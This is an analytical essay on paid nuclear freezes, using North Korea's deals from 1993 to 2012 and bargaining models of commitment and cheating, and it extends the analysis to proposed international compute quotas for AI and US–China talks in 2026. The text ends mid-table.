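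The billion-dollar figure is older than the Agreed Framework. In 1993 Israel was trying to stop North Korea from selling Iran a missile that could reach Israeli cities. The Christian Science Monitor's *Israeli-North Korean Fusion* reported that North Korea would cancel the sale if Israel arranged $1 billion of investment in gold mines and other projects. The American diplomat Kenneth Quinones (2008), in *VOA Note #18*, recalls the terms as $1 billion in cash, diplomatic relations and a visit by Israel's prime minister. The newspaper is the more reliable source, because Quinones was writing fifteen years later and got at least one date wrong. He describes a July 1993 meeting with an acting secretary of state who had left office that January.

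Washington persuaded Israel to break off the talks, partly because, according to Quinones, it feared that North Korea would then make similar demands of the United States. North Korea made such demands less than three years later, although Israel had never paid. It evidently learned this tactic without a successful sale, though Israel's willingness to discuss one may have encouraged it. The Algemeiner's *North Korea Tried to Extort $1 Billion From Israel* (2018) reports that a North Korean diplomat who later defected says his government asked Israel for $1 billion again in 1999, this time in cash, and that Israel refused.

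The missile talks still led to a pause in testing. In September 1999, a year after its rocket flew over Japan, North Korea agreed to stop testing long-range missiles while talks with the United States continued. The United States paid no cash in return, but it promised to relax some economic sanctions and did so nine months later. North Korea did not launch another long-range missile until July 2006, so the pause lasted almost seven years, including more than three after the Agreed Framework had collapsed.

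Exports continued, so the United States got only the part of the bargain it had paid for. North Korea also treated the exports as separate from its own missile programme. Its negotiator, Jang Chang Chon, said in Kuala Lumpur that the missiles were for self-defence and that Washington had no right to demand a freeze, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-N. Korea Talks End in Stalemate*. Kim Jong Il offered to give up long-range rockets if other countries launched North Korea's satellites, but he then told South Korean visitors that he had been joking, or partly joking. The United States and North Korea held another round of talks that November but reached no agreement.

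### Paying for Yongbyon a second time

North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. Four months later, it reached a deal in the Six-Party Talks with the United States, China, South Korea, Japan and Russia. Of the four sequences, this one gives critics of payments their strongest evidence. North Korea had extracted the plutonium from the fuel rods stored under the first deal, used some of it in the test, and then obtained a second deal.

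North Korea would receive 50,000 tons of heavy fuel oil for shutting down its main plants at Yongbyon, then the rest of a package worth up to 1 million tons for disabling them and declaring its nuclear programmes. Disabling meant removing or damaging equipment so that the plants would take months to restart. The partners could deliver some of the aid in other forms, such as steel for repairing power stations.

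The governments openly described the arrangement as an exchange, "action for action", and Manyin and Nikitin write that the other countries seemed to adjust their shipments to the pace of the disabling work. By December 2008 North Korea had received about 600,000 tons of oil and equivalents. The United States had delivered its full share of 200,000 tons for $146 million, or about $730 a ton, more than four times what KEDO had paid per ton in 2001. Japan had sent nothing because of a dispute over citizens whom North Korea had abducted. Washington also took North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

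In return, North Korea shut the reactor in July 2007, readmitted inspectors, disabled much of the equipment and blew up the reactor's cooling tower. The talks stalled in December 2008 because the parties could not agree how to verify North Korea's declaration. In April 2009 North Korea launched another rocket, expelled the inspectors after the UN Security Council condemned the launch, and said it was reprocessing fuel again. That month it also began converting the disabled fuel-rod plant into the enrichment hall that Hecker later saw.

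North Korea tested a second nuclear device on 25 May 2009. Five days later Robert Gates, the American defence secretary, told a conference in Singapore that he was "tired of buying the same horse twice". This was a fair description of Yongbyon. The United States had supplied oil for eight years to keep the small reactor and the reprocessing plant idle, and then supplied more to have them shut down again.

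The remark is less fair as an account of what went wrong, because each deal had so far paid for a temporary pause at the plants, with dismantling to come later. The United States had also stopped paying under the first deal after discovering the enrichment programme. The second pause was not obviously more expensive than the first. North Korea received fuel at a rate of about 400,000 tons a year between July 2007 and December 2008, compared with 500,000 tons a year under the Agreed Framework, which had also promised two reactors.

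The timing of the offer suggests that the nuclear test helped bring it about, but similar proposals came earlier. In June 2004, the United States proposed a freeze followed by dismantling, with talks on energy and sanctions. In September 2005, more than a year before the test, the five countries declared their willingness to provide energy aid. The test may have made Washington more eager to settle without being the source of the bargain.

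### Food for a moratorium in 2012

The fourth deal was the smallest and the shortest. On 29 February 2012, two months after Kim Jong Un succeeded his father, the United States and North Korea announced an understanding in separate statements. North Korea would suspend nuclear tests, long-range missile launches and enrichment at Yongbyon, and let inspectors return. The United States would provide 240,000 tons of food, mostly products for young children and pregnant women, which would be less useful to soldiers than rice.

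On 16 March North Korea announced that it would launch a satellite to mark the hundredth anniversary of Kim Il Sung's birth. American officials said they had warned that a launch would end the deal, since a satellite launcher uses much the same technology as a long-range missile. North Korea maintained that a satellite was not a missile. The rocket broke apart soon after takeoff on 13 April. The United States delivered no food, and the inspectors never returned.

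American officials announced the food aid and the moratorium together and suspended the food once North Korea announced the launch. This suggested that the two were linked, although officials again said that they did not link food to politics. They said they suspended the food because a government that had just broken its word could not be trusted to distribute it as promised. That concern was reasonable, but acting on it made the food depend on North Korea's conduct over missiles.

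Of the capabilities in these episodes, the enrichment plant looks most like one that North Korea displayed in order to be paid for suspending it. It showed the plant to Hecker in November 2010 and 15 months later agreed to suspend it. Yet North Korea then gave up the whole payment, 240,000 tons of food, to launch one rocket. The anniversary, or the rocket itself, must have mattered more to the new leader than the food.

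### When a half-built capability is worth most

*Atomic Leverage*, by the political scientist Tristan Volpe (2017), offers a theory of when a country can turn a nuclear programme into concessions. Volpe calls the capacity to build a bomb "nuclear latency". A country that bargains with this capacity has to convince the other side both that it will continue toward a bomb if it gets nothing and that it will stop if it gets what it wants.

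A country's bargaining leverage rises and then falls as its nuclear programme grows. A country with only a research programme struggles to make its threat to build a bomb believable, because the bomb is many years away and the other side can wait. A large, mature programme makes the threat believable, but the country then has more plants to close, more material to account for and more places to hide some of it, so its promise to stop is less credible. Volpe places the "sweet spot" between these stages, when a country first becomes able to enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium.

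A simple calculation shows why. What a buyer gets from a deal depends on two chances multiplied together:

chance that payment prevents a bomb = chance of a bomb without a deal × chance that the country keeps its promise

The percentages below are invented to illustrate the argument.

| Stage of the programme | Chance of a bomb without a deal | Chance the country keeps its promise | Chance that payment prevents a bomb |
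|---|---|---|---|
| Research only | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| First plant that makes bomb material | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Large programme with tested weapons | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |

A buyer should pay most in the middle row, because there is little to prevent in the top row and the payment will probably be wasted in the bottom row.

North Korea's two plutonium deals fit this pattern. In 1994, when it could make bomb material but had not tested a weapon, it obtained an open-ended supply of oil and the promise of two reactors. In 2007, after it had tested a bomb, it obtained a fixed amount of fuel. Volpe (2015), who developed the theory in his doctoral thesis, *Proliferation Persuasion*, uses North Korea there as an example of a country whose programme was too advanced for it to make a strong promise without giving up much, citing its reluctance to disable the programme in 2007.

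Volpe argues that an advanced country can still get a deal, but it has to give up a lot at the start for modest rewards. Outside mediators and limits on how quickly it could build a bomb can also make its promise more believable. He advises Washington to keep providing the agreed benefits for as long as the agreement lasts, so that the other side has no excuse to cheat. KEDO delivered oil late and fell further behind on the reactors, which gave North Korea such an excuse.

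The theory gives mixed support to the charge that payment encouraged North Korea to create new leverage. It implies that a country interested mainly in payment should stop building at the middle of the curve. North Korea kept going, which suggests that it wanted the weapons themselves. But critics believe North Korea started a second programme after selling the first, and the theory allows for this too, because each new capability might have its own profitable middle stage.

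Volpe's evidence cannot settle whether payment encouraged North Korea to create new leverage. He tested the theory partly on North Korea, so the country's behavior does not independently confirm it. He also studied only a few cases, and in each one a government chose to bargain.

### Evidence of other motives

Countries were using their nuclear programmes as bargaining leverage long before the Agreed Framework. *Threatening Proliferation* (Volpe, 2018) describes a 1975 CIA study which found that several American allies had tried to obtain military help or other favours by hinting that they might build nuclear weapons. Japan had used its nuclear programme in bargaining for the return of Okinawa. The CIA expected such cases to become more common. North Korea could have learned from these examples, or worked out the idea for itself, even if it had never received American oil.

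North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes also predate the Agreed Framework. Its small reactor was running by 1986, and before signing the agreement it was already exporting missiles and had named a price for stopping. Countries rarely build expensive nuclear plants "simply to accumulate negotiating chips", a phrase Volpe quotes from another scholar. They more often begin for other reasons and discover the bargaining value later.

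The secret centrifuge programme is the best candidate for a new threat that North Korea developed after 1994. It either began or greatly expanded during the freeze, while North Korea was receiving fuel oil under the agreement. But North Korea hid the programme and then denied it for years, which is odd if the aim was to be paid for giving it up. The programme makes more sense as a second route to the bomb, although North Korea did bargain with it after it was exposed.

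Fear of attack explains much of North Korea's behavior that payment does not. In a lecture in February 1999, Desaix Anderson, KEDO's executive director, said that Pyongyang's overriding goal was survival. He thought that its leaders feared hostile powers led by the United States and the collapse of their own economy, and had hoped that the Agreed Framework would end American hostility. They took the late oil deliveries and the remaining sanctions as signs that the hostility continued. Libya gave up its centrifuges in 2003 in exchange for relief from sanctions. After NATO aircraft attacked Libya in March 2011, North Korea's Foreign Ministry said that Libya had been tricked into disarming.

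The Arms Control Association's *Negotiating an End to North Korea's Missile-Making*, published in 2000, goes further and rejects the word "blackmail". It argues that North Korea was playing tit-for-tat, cooperating when the United States cooperated and retaliating when the United States broke its word. This explains several events well, including the decision to stop testing missiles, but it does not explain enrichment. North Korea stepped up its purchases of centrifuge parts in early 1999, at about the time it was agreeing to open Kumchang-ri, and a government playing tit-for-tat would not have done both.

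### Comparing years with and without payment

Two periods in which the United States paid North Korea little or nothing offer a partial test of what payment did. Washington spent almost nothing on energy aid to North Korea from 2003 to 2006, and during those years North Korea extracted the plutonium from its stored fuel rods and tested a bomb. The United States has not paid for a freeze since the 2012 deal failed, and North Korea has since carried out four of its six nuclear tests and tested missiles that could reach the American mainland.

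North Korea kept building during these periods even though the payments had ended. This does not show what a policy of never paying would have achieved, because by 2003 North Korea had already received eight years of oil and could hope for more if it became dangerous enough. The 2007 deal would have rewarded that hope. Building had also become easier for reasons unrelated to the payments. The Bush administration was more hostile than its predecessor, China and South Korea kept sending aid, and the inspectors had left.

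There is no proper comparison for North Korea, because no similar country, equally poor and equally afraid of attack, asked for payment and was firmly refused from the beginning. These episodes also do not show whether other governments took a lesson from North Korea's success, which was half of Gilman's worry.

The evidence supports the narrower judgement that North Korea sold pauses and access when it found a buyer, and that payment probably influenced when it stopped a plant or opened a site. There is little sign that payment determined which weapons it built. The test moratorium suggests that a buyer can refuse an extravagant demand and still get something useful, at least when the buyer has other things to offer.

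## Why a paid freeze can fail even when both sides want it

The Agreed Framework collapsed even though both governments were getting something they valued from it. North Korea had received more than 3 million tons of oil, and the United States had kept the small reactor idle, typically for less than $100 million a year.

### Three explanations of 1994–2002

Scholars and former officials explain the failure in three main ways. One group holds that North Korea meant to cheat throughout. In this view, it wanted bombs, signed the Framework to gain time and oil, and turned to uranium because inspectors were watching its plutonium. A more sympathetic group holds that North Korea was ready to keep the bargain but bought centrifuges as insurance when the Americans proved unreliable. Aoki (2018), in *The Domestic Politics of Implementation*, supports part of this view by questioning the common assumption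 that Washington was carrying out its promises smoothly. The third explanation is that each government feared being left with nothing once it had given up its leverage, so each put off the steps it could not take back. This could happen even if both sides acted in good faith and the oil arrived on time.

These accounts imply different effects from paying on time. If North Korea always meant to cheat, it would have taken the oil and bought the centrifuges anyway. If it was insuring itself against an unreliable payer, timely deliveries might have kept the enrichment programme small. If it feared being abandoned after it disarmed, timely deliveries would have helped only if the United States had also made it hard for itself to stop paying later.

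Some evidence counts against the simplest version of the claim that North Korea always meant to cheat. Lawrence points out that in 1993 the country offered to dismantle a plutonium complex that was close to large-scale production, when its uranium work had not gone beyond modest centrifuge studies. If it had wanted bombs above all, it would have been trading its best route to them for one that barely existed. It would also have been asking for power reactors that it could not run without foreign help, and suppliers would have withdrawn that help if it built a bomb.

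But the Framework that North Korea signed let it keep the small reactor, the reprocessing plant and the spent rods for years, so it gave up much less at the start than Lawrence's argument suggests. Without a deal in 1994, it also faced sanctions and possibly war. A different argument for North Korea's good faith, published in the Foreign Service Journal (2007), is that it stopped reprocessing in autumn 1991, three years before it signed, and did not resume until 2003. The early part of that pause is weak evidence, because the reactor's fuel stayed in the core until May 1994, leaving little to reprocess. The eight years after 1994 are better evidence, although inspectors were watching and the oil was arriving.

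### Fearon's commitment problem

The fear of being left with nothing is an example of a commitment problem. Both sides prefer a deal to no deal, but one of them will later have reason to break it, so they cannot reach it or cannot keep it. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) uses the idea to explain why sensible governments sometimes fight wars that leave both worse off than a settlement would. This can happen even when neither government is greedy or mistaken about the other, because no court or police force can make a state keep its promises.

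In an invented example of Fearon's model, two states, A and B, divide something worth 1 unit a year. They value each year's benefits at 90 per cent of the previous year's, so the full stream is worth 10 units today. B would have a 70 per cent chance of winning a war this year but only 30 per cent from next year on, because A is growing stronger. Fighting a war would reduce B's payoff by 2 units.

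value to B of fighting now = 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5

value to B of waiting = 1 + 0.9 × (0.3 × 10 − 2) = 1.9

If B waits, A can give it at most the whole unit this year. From next year, A will leave B only as much as B could get by fighting, which will then be very little. B therefore attacks. Yet a permanent split of the benefits, with 60 per cent for B and 40 per cent for A, would give B 6 units and A 4, whereas A can expect at most 3 from a war now. The split fails because A would have no reason to honour it once it was stronger.

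North Korea was in a position like B's, except that it would have caused its own decline by disarming. Lawrence argues that plutonium was the main reason the United States was negotiating and therefore North Korea's only real bargaining chip. Once the plants were gone, Washington might have stopped supplying reactor fuel or withdrawn its ambassador from Pyongyang. The Americans had a similar worry about paying first, because North Korea might have refused to dismantle anything once it had two finished reactors.

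Fearon also considers bargains over things that are sources of strength. In 1939 Stalin demanded tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and a war followed that both sides had wanted to avoid. A plutonium plant is similar, because a state that hands it over is weaker in the next negotiation. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that several such breakdowns share a mechanism. Lawrence concludes from this work that the trouble comes from how incentives will change over time.

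Small steps can sometimes avoid the problem. In Fearon (1996), *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, two states bargain over territory that also supplies military strength. They avoid war if they can divide the territory as finely as they like and if each small transfer changes the odds of victory only slightly, because no single loss is worth fighting over. War becomes possible if one transfer causes a jump in strength, as control of the far bank of a river might. Even when the states avoid war, the weaker one can lose almost everything through a series of small concessions if a little extra territory greatly improves the odds of victory.

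The KEDO Supply Agreement applied the same idea by matching North Korea's disarmament to stages of reactor construction. But North Korea's concessions were easier to divide than the reactors it was promised. It could have shipped its 8,000 spent rods abroad in batches, while a half-built reactor generates no electricity. A compute deal would be easier to divide, since a state could switch off chips in batches and receive a payment for each batch.

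Dividing a concession can create new problems, as the United States and Iran found in 2009. Lawrence describes a plan to send 1,200 kilograms of Iran's low-enriched uranium abroad, where other countries would make it into fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. The Americans wanted the uranium in one shipment. Iran feared that they would then lose interest, and asked for three shipments, each exchanged for finished fuel. The plan broke down over this because Iran was still enriching, so under a slow exchange its stock would never have dropped far below the amount needed for one bomb. Months later, Iran agreed to let Turkey hold the uranium during the exchange, but the Americans rejected the offer because Iran had enriched so much more by then.

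### The reactors as a pledge

Lawrence uses the commitment problem to reinterpret the whole Framework. He argues that the reactors were a pledge, whereas the usual view treats them as a reward for giving up plutonium. In his account, spending billions of dollars to build reactors in North Korea would show that the United States and its allies meant to have normal relations with the country, and would give them a reason to maintain those relations.

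He borrows a distinction from Fearon's later work on signals. A government can make a promise believable by spending money it cannot get back, which shows that it is serious now, or by tying its own hands so that breaking the promise later would hurt it. Building light-water reactors does some of both. Construction accounts for about 70 per cent of the cost of nuclear power, so most of the money is spent before a reactor produces anything, and the builders can recover it only if the reactor runs well for decades. North Korea would have needed imported fuel, foreign engineers, and access to the international pools that insure reactors against accidents. The suppliers would have had a stake in its safety and could have shut down much of its industry by withdrawing their help.

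The order of the steps fits this reading. American law barred delivering a reactor's nuclear components to a country not in good standing with the IAEA, so the American negotiators asked experts how much of a reactor builders could complete without those parts. Gary Samore, an American official involved, told Lawrence that the aim was to give North Korea a reason to admit the inspectors, because the project would otherwise stop with a great deal already built. The unfinished construction would also have put pressure on Washington to sign a nuclear cooperation agreement with a government it had never recognised.

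Whether the reactors were a reward or a pledge makes a practical difference, as this summary of Lawrence's contrast shows.

| | If the reactors were a reward | If the reactors were a pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the payer | The lower the better | A high cost makes the promise believable |
| Who pays | Unimportant | The United States, because North Korea doubted its intentions |
| Timing | After North Korea disarms | Before it disarms, or in step with it |
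| A secret enrichment programme | Cheating | Insurance in case the deal collapses |

Lawrence argues that the financing that made the deal affordable for Washington also damaged it. South Korea and Japan were to lend most of the money for the reactors, so their spending was little evidence of American intentions. He thinks this is why North Korea fought so hard over whose name the reactors would carry. Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, told him that the North Koreans wanted the United States to be "on the hook". The reactors would have meant that the United States was "hardwired in", but the administration could not find a way to pay for more of the project.

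Congress judged the deal as a purchase. At a Senate hearing on 19 January 1995, the chairman, Frank Murkowski, compared what each country would get. Gary Milhollin, a nonproliferation expert, asked why North Korea wanted nuclear reactors when the United States could supply coal-fired plants faster and for much less. Supporters of the deal conceded that conventional plants would have been better, but said North Korea would not accept them. They defended the freeze for what it stopped, and hardly mentioned that an expensive, slow project might bind both sides to the deal. Lawrence says the hearings produced a ban on American money for the reactors and an effective ceiling of $30 million a year on contributions to KEDO. The ceiling held only until 1998.

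A payer in this position can make its promise more believable by spending more, earlier and in ways it cannot undo, but each of these makes the deal harder to defend to voters who see it as a bribe.

### How well the evidence fits

Lawrence's best evidence is that North Korea kept asking for reactors, although coal or oil plants would have been easier to connect to its weak grid. He found no sign in 178 American documents from June 1993 to October 1994 that the two sides had negotiated over such plants, and he reports only one brief attempt, in August 1994. After the Framework collapsed, North Korea's Foreign Ministry called light-water reactors "a physical guarantee of confidence building".

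North Korea might have preferred light-water reactors for other reasons. They were worth more than conventional plants, they carried prestige, and their spent fuel would still have contained plutonium. They were also slow to build, which suited a government that wanted to put off inspections. If the deal had instead supplied coal plants, which took three or four years to build, the same matched steps would have required North Korea to disarm by the late 1990s. A government planning to cheat could therefore have wanted these reactors as much as one looking for a lasting relationship.

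Some of the people Lawrence interviewed disagreed with him. Mitchell Reiss, a former official, described the reactors as a "shiny new toy" for North Korea, and Samore said "God knows" why it had insisted on them. Both blamed the collapse on North Korean cheating. Lawrence replies that they dealt with North Korea after the choice of reactors was settled, and that their own descriptions of the project's advantages match his. Reiss did say that the reactors would have kept Americans and their allies closely involved in the country for a very long time. This shows that some officials saw the project's political uses, but not that North Korea asked for the reactors for that reason.

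Lawrence's other main evidence is that North Korea's nuclear activity varied with KEDO's fortunes. If North Korea saw the project as a sign of American intentions, it should have hedged when KEDO was in trouble and held back when KEDO was doing well. The delivery record and the enrichment evidence allow a rough check of this prediction.

| Period | KEDO and its members | North Korea | Does it fit? |
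|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1996 | Oil deadlines met so far; reactor Supply Agreement signed the previous December | Agreed to trade missile technology for Pakistani enrichment technology, according to the defector Hwang | No |
| 1997 | KEDO in debt and oil late, but work at the reactor site began | Began buying centrifuge equipment, on Lawrence's dating | Partly |
| 1998 | Oil late again | Started maintenance at the frozen reprocessing plant | Yes |
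| Early 1999 | The previous year's oil arrived four months late | Stepped up its centrifuge purchases | Yes |
| Late 2001 | Oil late, but a record year of spending on the reactors; a more hostile president in Washington | Sought centrifuge materials in large quantities | Only in part |
| December 2002 | Oil suspended | Restarted the frozen plants | Yes |

The match is good for the frozen plutonium plants, where North Korea responded openly and quickly to problems with the oil deliveries, but much weaker for enrichment. If Hwang was right about the date, North Korea arranged its deal with Pakistan before KEDO had missed an oil deadline. It made its largest known purchases when construction of the reactors was finally progressing, although Lawrence could answer that the change of American president mattered more than that progress.

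Even where North Korea's actions closely coincided with KEDO's difficulties, the timing is weaker evidence than it seems that the difficulties caused the actions. KEDO was late or short of money for most of the period from 1997 to 2002, so almost anything North Korea did in those years would have coincided with some difficulty. Part of the pattern also reflects the payers' reactions to North Korea, whose submarine landing in 1996 and rocket launch in 1998 delayed the reactors.

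The commitment problem still explains much that the rival accounts leave out, including the long arguments over sequence and why both governments left their most important steps until last. It would also have given North Korea a reason to hedge even if every fuel oil shipment had arrived on time. But North Korea would have bought the same centrifuges whether it was insuring itself or cheating, so the purchases alone don't show which it was doing. Lawrence suggests that hedges can help stabilise a bargain, because each side knows that the other has something to fall back on. A secret hedge cannot provide that reassurance, and when the Americans discovered North Korea's, opponents of the deal used it to end the agreement. North Korea probably wanted better relations if it could get them and a route to the bomb if it could not.

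### When paying for restraint can work

William Spaniel's *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (2019) models when one state can use concessions to stop another from building nuclear weapons. In its bargaining game, which has no fixed end, one state can pay to build weapons that would strengthen it, and its rival can offer concessions or attack. The rival need not offer concessions if its threat to attack is believable or if the weapons would cost the state more than they are worth, because the state won't build them in either case. Otherwise, the rival offers concessions immediately and the state accepts them.

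Suppose that nuclear weapons would let a state extract concessions worth 5 units a year and that building them would cost it the equivalent of 3 units a year, for a net gain of 2. If its rival offers 3 units a year for restraint, the state gets 3 instead of 2 and the rival gives up 3 instead of 5. Both gain because they split the 3 units that would have been spent on weapons. The deal is self-enforcing because the rival knows that the state will start building if the payments stop.

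A paid freeze works only while the state can still build nuclear weapons. Spaniel (2016), in *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, explains that a state that expects to lose this ability knows its rival will then stop paying, and may build while it can. North Korea's ability to undo the freeze, a common criticism of the Agreed Framework, also gave the United States a continuing reason to send oil. The dismantling that was supposed to follow would have removed that reason. On this theory, a permanent paid freeze might have been more stable than one leading to disarmament, though the United States would have had to pay indefinitely and live with the risk of a quick restart.

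Spaniel's other explanation for failure is uncertainty. The payer may not know how close the state is to a bomb, or what it has already done in secret. An offer large enough to satisfy the most capable state it might be facing would be wasteful if the state were far less capable, so the payer may do best with a smaller offer that the state might refuse. This describes the American position in the 1990s fairly well. Making weapons more expensive to build can help both sides, because the payer becomes more willing to offer a deal. *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a Duck of Minerva blog post on an early version of the theory, says the cost has to be bearable for the state but high enough to be unattractive.

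The post also mentions that the theory assumes nobody can develop weapons in secret. This assumption limits how far the theory applies to North Korea. The post lists Libya, South Korea and Australia as successes. Libya is an uncomfortable example because North Korea cited the NATO attack on it as a warning against disarming.

A deal may also fail because one state expects the danger of attack to grow. In Spaniel (2015), *Arms Negotiation, War Exhaustion, and the Credibility of Preventive War*, a rival cannot credibly threaten war today but will be able to later. The rival will then no longer need to make concessions, so the other state has to arm before that happens. North Korea may have reasoned like this in early 2003, when the United States was preparing to invade Iraq and would have found a second war difficult, though the oil shipments had already stopped by then.

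Bas and Coe explain timing differently in *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018). They argue that a deal is possible only if the two sides would otherwise face a costly conflict, and that it is most likely when a nuclear programme is rudimentary or close to success. A late deal has to be more generous, but it is easier to enforce because a state that breaks it faces immediate attack, whereas breaking an early deal brings only sanctions. But a state that expects a generous late offer will turn down an early one and keep building.

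The apparent conflict with Volpe's theory that bargaining leverage peaks in the middle of a programme is partly a matter of labels. A country that has just built its first reprocessing plant is halfway to a mature arsenal but close to its first bomb. North Korea in 1994 fits both descriptions. It also meets Bas and Coe's condition about conflict, because it was close to war with the United States.

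### A simple model of secret cheating

The simple model below covers a case that the early version of Spaniel's theory left out, in which a state takes the money and builds in secret. The model does not appear in any of these works. Its numbers are invented, and the units could be anything the state values.

| Symbol | Meaning | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Payment the state receives each year while the deal lasts | To be found |
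| g | Extra benefit from a year of secret cheating | 10 |
| q | Chance that the payer catches a year's cheating | 0.5 or 0.05 |
| w | What the state receives each year after it is caught | 2 |
| d | Value today of one unit received next year (the discount factor) | 0.9 |

Consider a state deciding whether to cheat this year. It gains g immediately, and it still collects this year's payment. With chance q, the payer catches it, and from next year on it receives w instead of p. The loss of p − w every year, starting next year, is worth d(p − w)/(1 − d) today. The state complies if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

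q × d(p − w)/(1 − d) ≥ g

Rearranging this gives the smallest payment that will keep it honest:

p ≥ w + g(1 − d)/(dq)

With a detection chance of 0.5, the second term is 10 × 0.1/(0.9 × 0.5), or about 2.2, so the payer must offer 4.2 units a year. With a detection chance of 0.05, the second term rises to 22.2 and the payment to 24.2, more than twice the yearly gain from cheating. A cheating state receives both the payment and the gain until it is caught, so the payment deters cheating only because the state would lose it if caught. At a detection chance of 0.05, the state can expect to cheat for about 20 years before being caught.

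| Conditions | Promise needed if q = 0.5 | Promise needed if q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments always arrive, and exposure leaves the state with 2 a year | 4.2 | 24.2 |
| Payments arrive only half the time | 8.4 | 48.4 |
| Exposure earns a new deal worth 12 a year | 14.2 | 34.2 |
| Each year there is a 10 per cent chance that the payer abandons the deal for its own reasons | 6.7 | 48.9 |

If payments arrive only half the time, a promise is worth half its face value, and the payer has to double the amount promised. Lateness alone matters far less. Oil that arrives four months late loses only about 3.5 per cent of its value at this discount factor, so in the model the delay to KEDO's tankers should hardly have mattered in itself. It could have mattered a great deal as a sign that the Americans might soon stop paying altogether. The last row of the table shows the effect of that fear. The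 state discounts the future more heavily because it may lose the payments even if it complies, so 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, replaces d in the formula.

The prospect of a new deal after exposure also raises the payment needed for a freeze, because the state has to lose something by being caught. Each unit it expects from the next deal adds a unit to the payment for this one. At a detection chance of 0.5, raising the value of the next deal (w) from 2 to 12 raises the payment needed by 10 units, to 14.2. Bas and Coe identify this risk in generous late deals.

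Larger payments deter cheating when detection is likely and exposure ends the payments. Each extra unit of yearly payment adds dq/(1 − d) to the expected cost of cheating, which is 4.5 units at a detection chance of 0.5 but only 0.45 at 0.05. If the payer forgives the state after exposure or negotiates an equally generous replacement, w rises along with p and the extra money doesn't deter cheating. A payer that could raise the detection chance from 0.05 to 0.5 would cut the payment it needs by 20 units a year, so it would save money if the added inspection cost less than that.

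Under the Agreed Framework, North Korea was likely to be caught if it cheated at the frozen plants, where a modest supply of oil was enough to keep the reactor idle, but unlikely to be caught cheating elsewhere. American intelligence did notice the centrifuge purchases, but the United States kept supplying oil for several more years. On these terms, 500,000 tons of oil a year could have been enough to secure the plutonium freeze but far too little to prevent enrichment.

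The model leaves out several things that mattered in the Korean case. The payer makes no decisions, so the model cannot reproduce the commitment problem, in which the payer stops paying because it no longer needs the deal. The gain from cheating is the same every year, although a secret enrichment plant becomes more valuable as the uranium accumulates. That gain should also rise when the payer looks unreliable, because a hidden programme is then worth more as insurance, and this would raise the payment needed further.

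The formula also assumes that the payer never accuses an innocent state. If false alarms were common, compliance would bring less reward and the payment would have to be larger. The formula does not cover a partial breach like that of 2002, after which the payer has to decide how much of the deal to cancel. It also measures everything in a single unit of value, although some governments may not sell a capability at any price the payer can afford, as North Korea's choice of a rocket over food aid in 2012 suggests.

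## What states might be paid for a compute quota, and whether payment could be relied on

No government is known to be offering to pay another to limit its compute. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to talk about AI risks and warn each other of incidents, but they have not publicly discussed a compute ceiling. The proposals for a ceiling come from researchers, who say more about what a state would get for accepting one than about how it could be sure of getting it.

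### US–China talks in late 2026

Xi Jinping, China's president, visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The results, which China's foreign ministry lists in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), include a $30 billion reciprocal tariff cut and the loan of two giant pandas. On AI, the two countries set up a dialogue about risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents, but the list includes no limit on compute and no payment for accepting one.

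American officials kept the agreement narrow. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the talks that prepared the incident channel left out chip export controls. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House announcement did not define "incident", and quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, as writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

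President Donald Trump has opposed a slowdown more directly, dismissing calls for one from the heads of leading American AI companies (Garekar, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026). A week after Xi's visit, he also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with six American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

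The November talks did not go much further. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The disputes over chips remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, less than a month before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

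### What the proposals offer, and to whom

The most detailed proposal comes from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to kill everyone. Its draft treaty of November 2025 would create a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. They would also have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into declared facilities, where inspectors could check how it was used.

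The two limits fit together. An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach the ceiling:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

In a companion essay, the MIRI Technical Governance Team describes how the coalition would attract members. States that joined could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial purposes. Poorer states would get technical help, and richer members would share the cost of monitoring. The countries that matter most to the plan, those that already hold many advanced chips, would be offered economic incentives and access to American and Chinese AI technology. The coalition would also fund safer jobs for researchers who used to develop AI.

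States that stayed out of the coalition would lose access to chips and chip-making equipment, and members would ban imports of their AI services. If one of these states moved toward superintelligence, the coalition could impose sanctions, then launch cyberattacks, and finally seize or disable hardware. The essay cites North Korea as a good example of how to deal with a state that defies such a regime, because most of the world imposed "crippling sanctions" after it left the NPT. This is an odd example, since North Korea now has about 60 warheads. The essay does not discuss the paid freeze that kept Yongbyon idle for eight years.

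Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China: Trade Throttling for Pacing* that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. They therefore think the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling", or holding back China's AI progress, to get a deal that binds both countries.

| Who is paid | In what | For what |
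|---|---|---|
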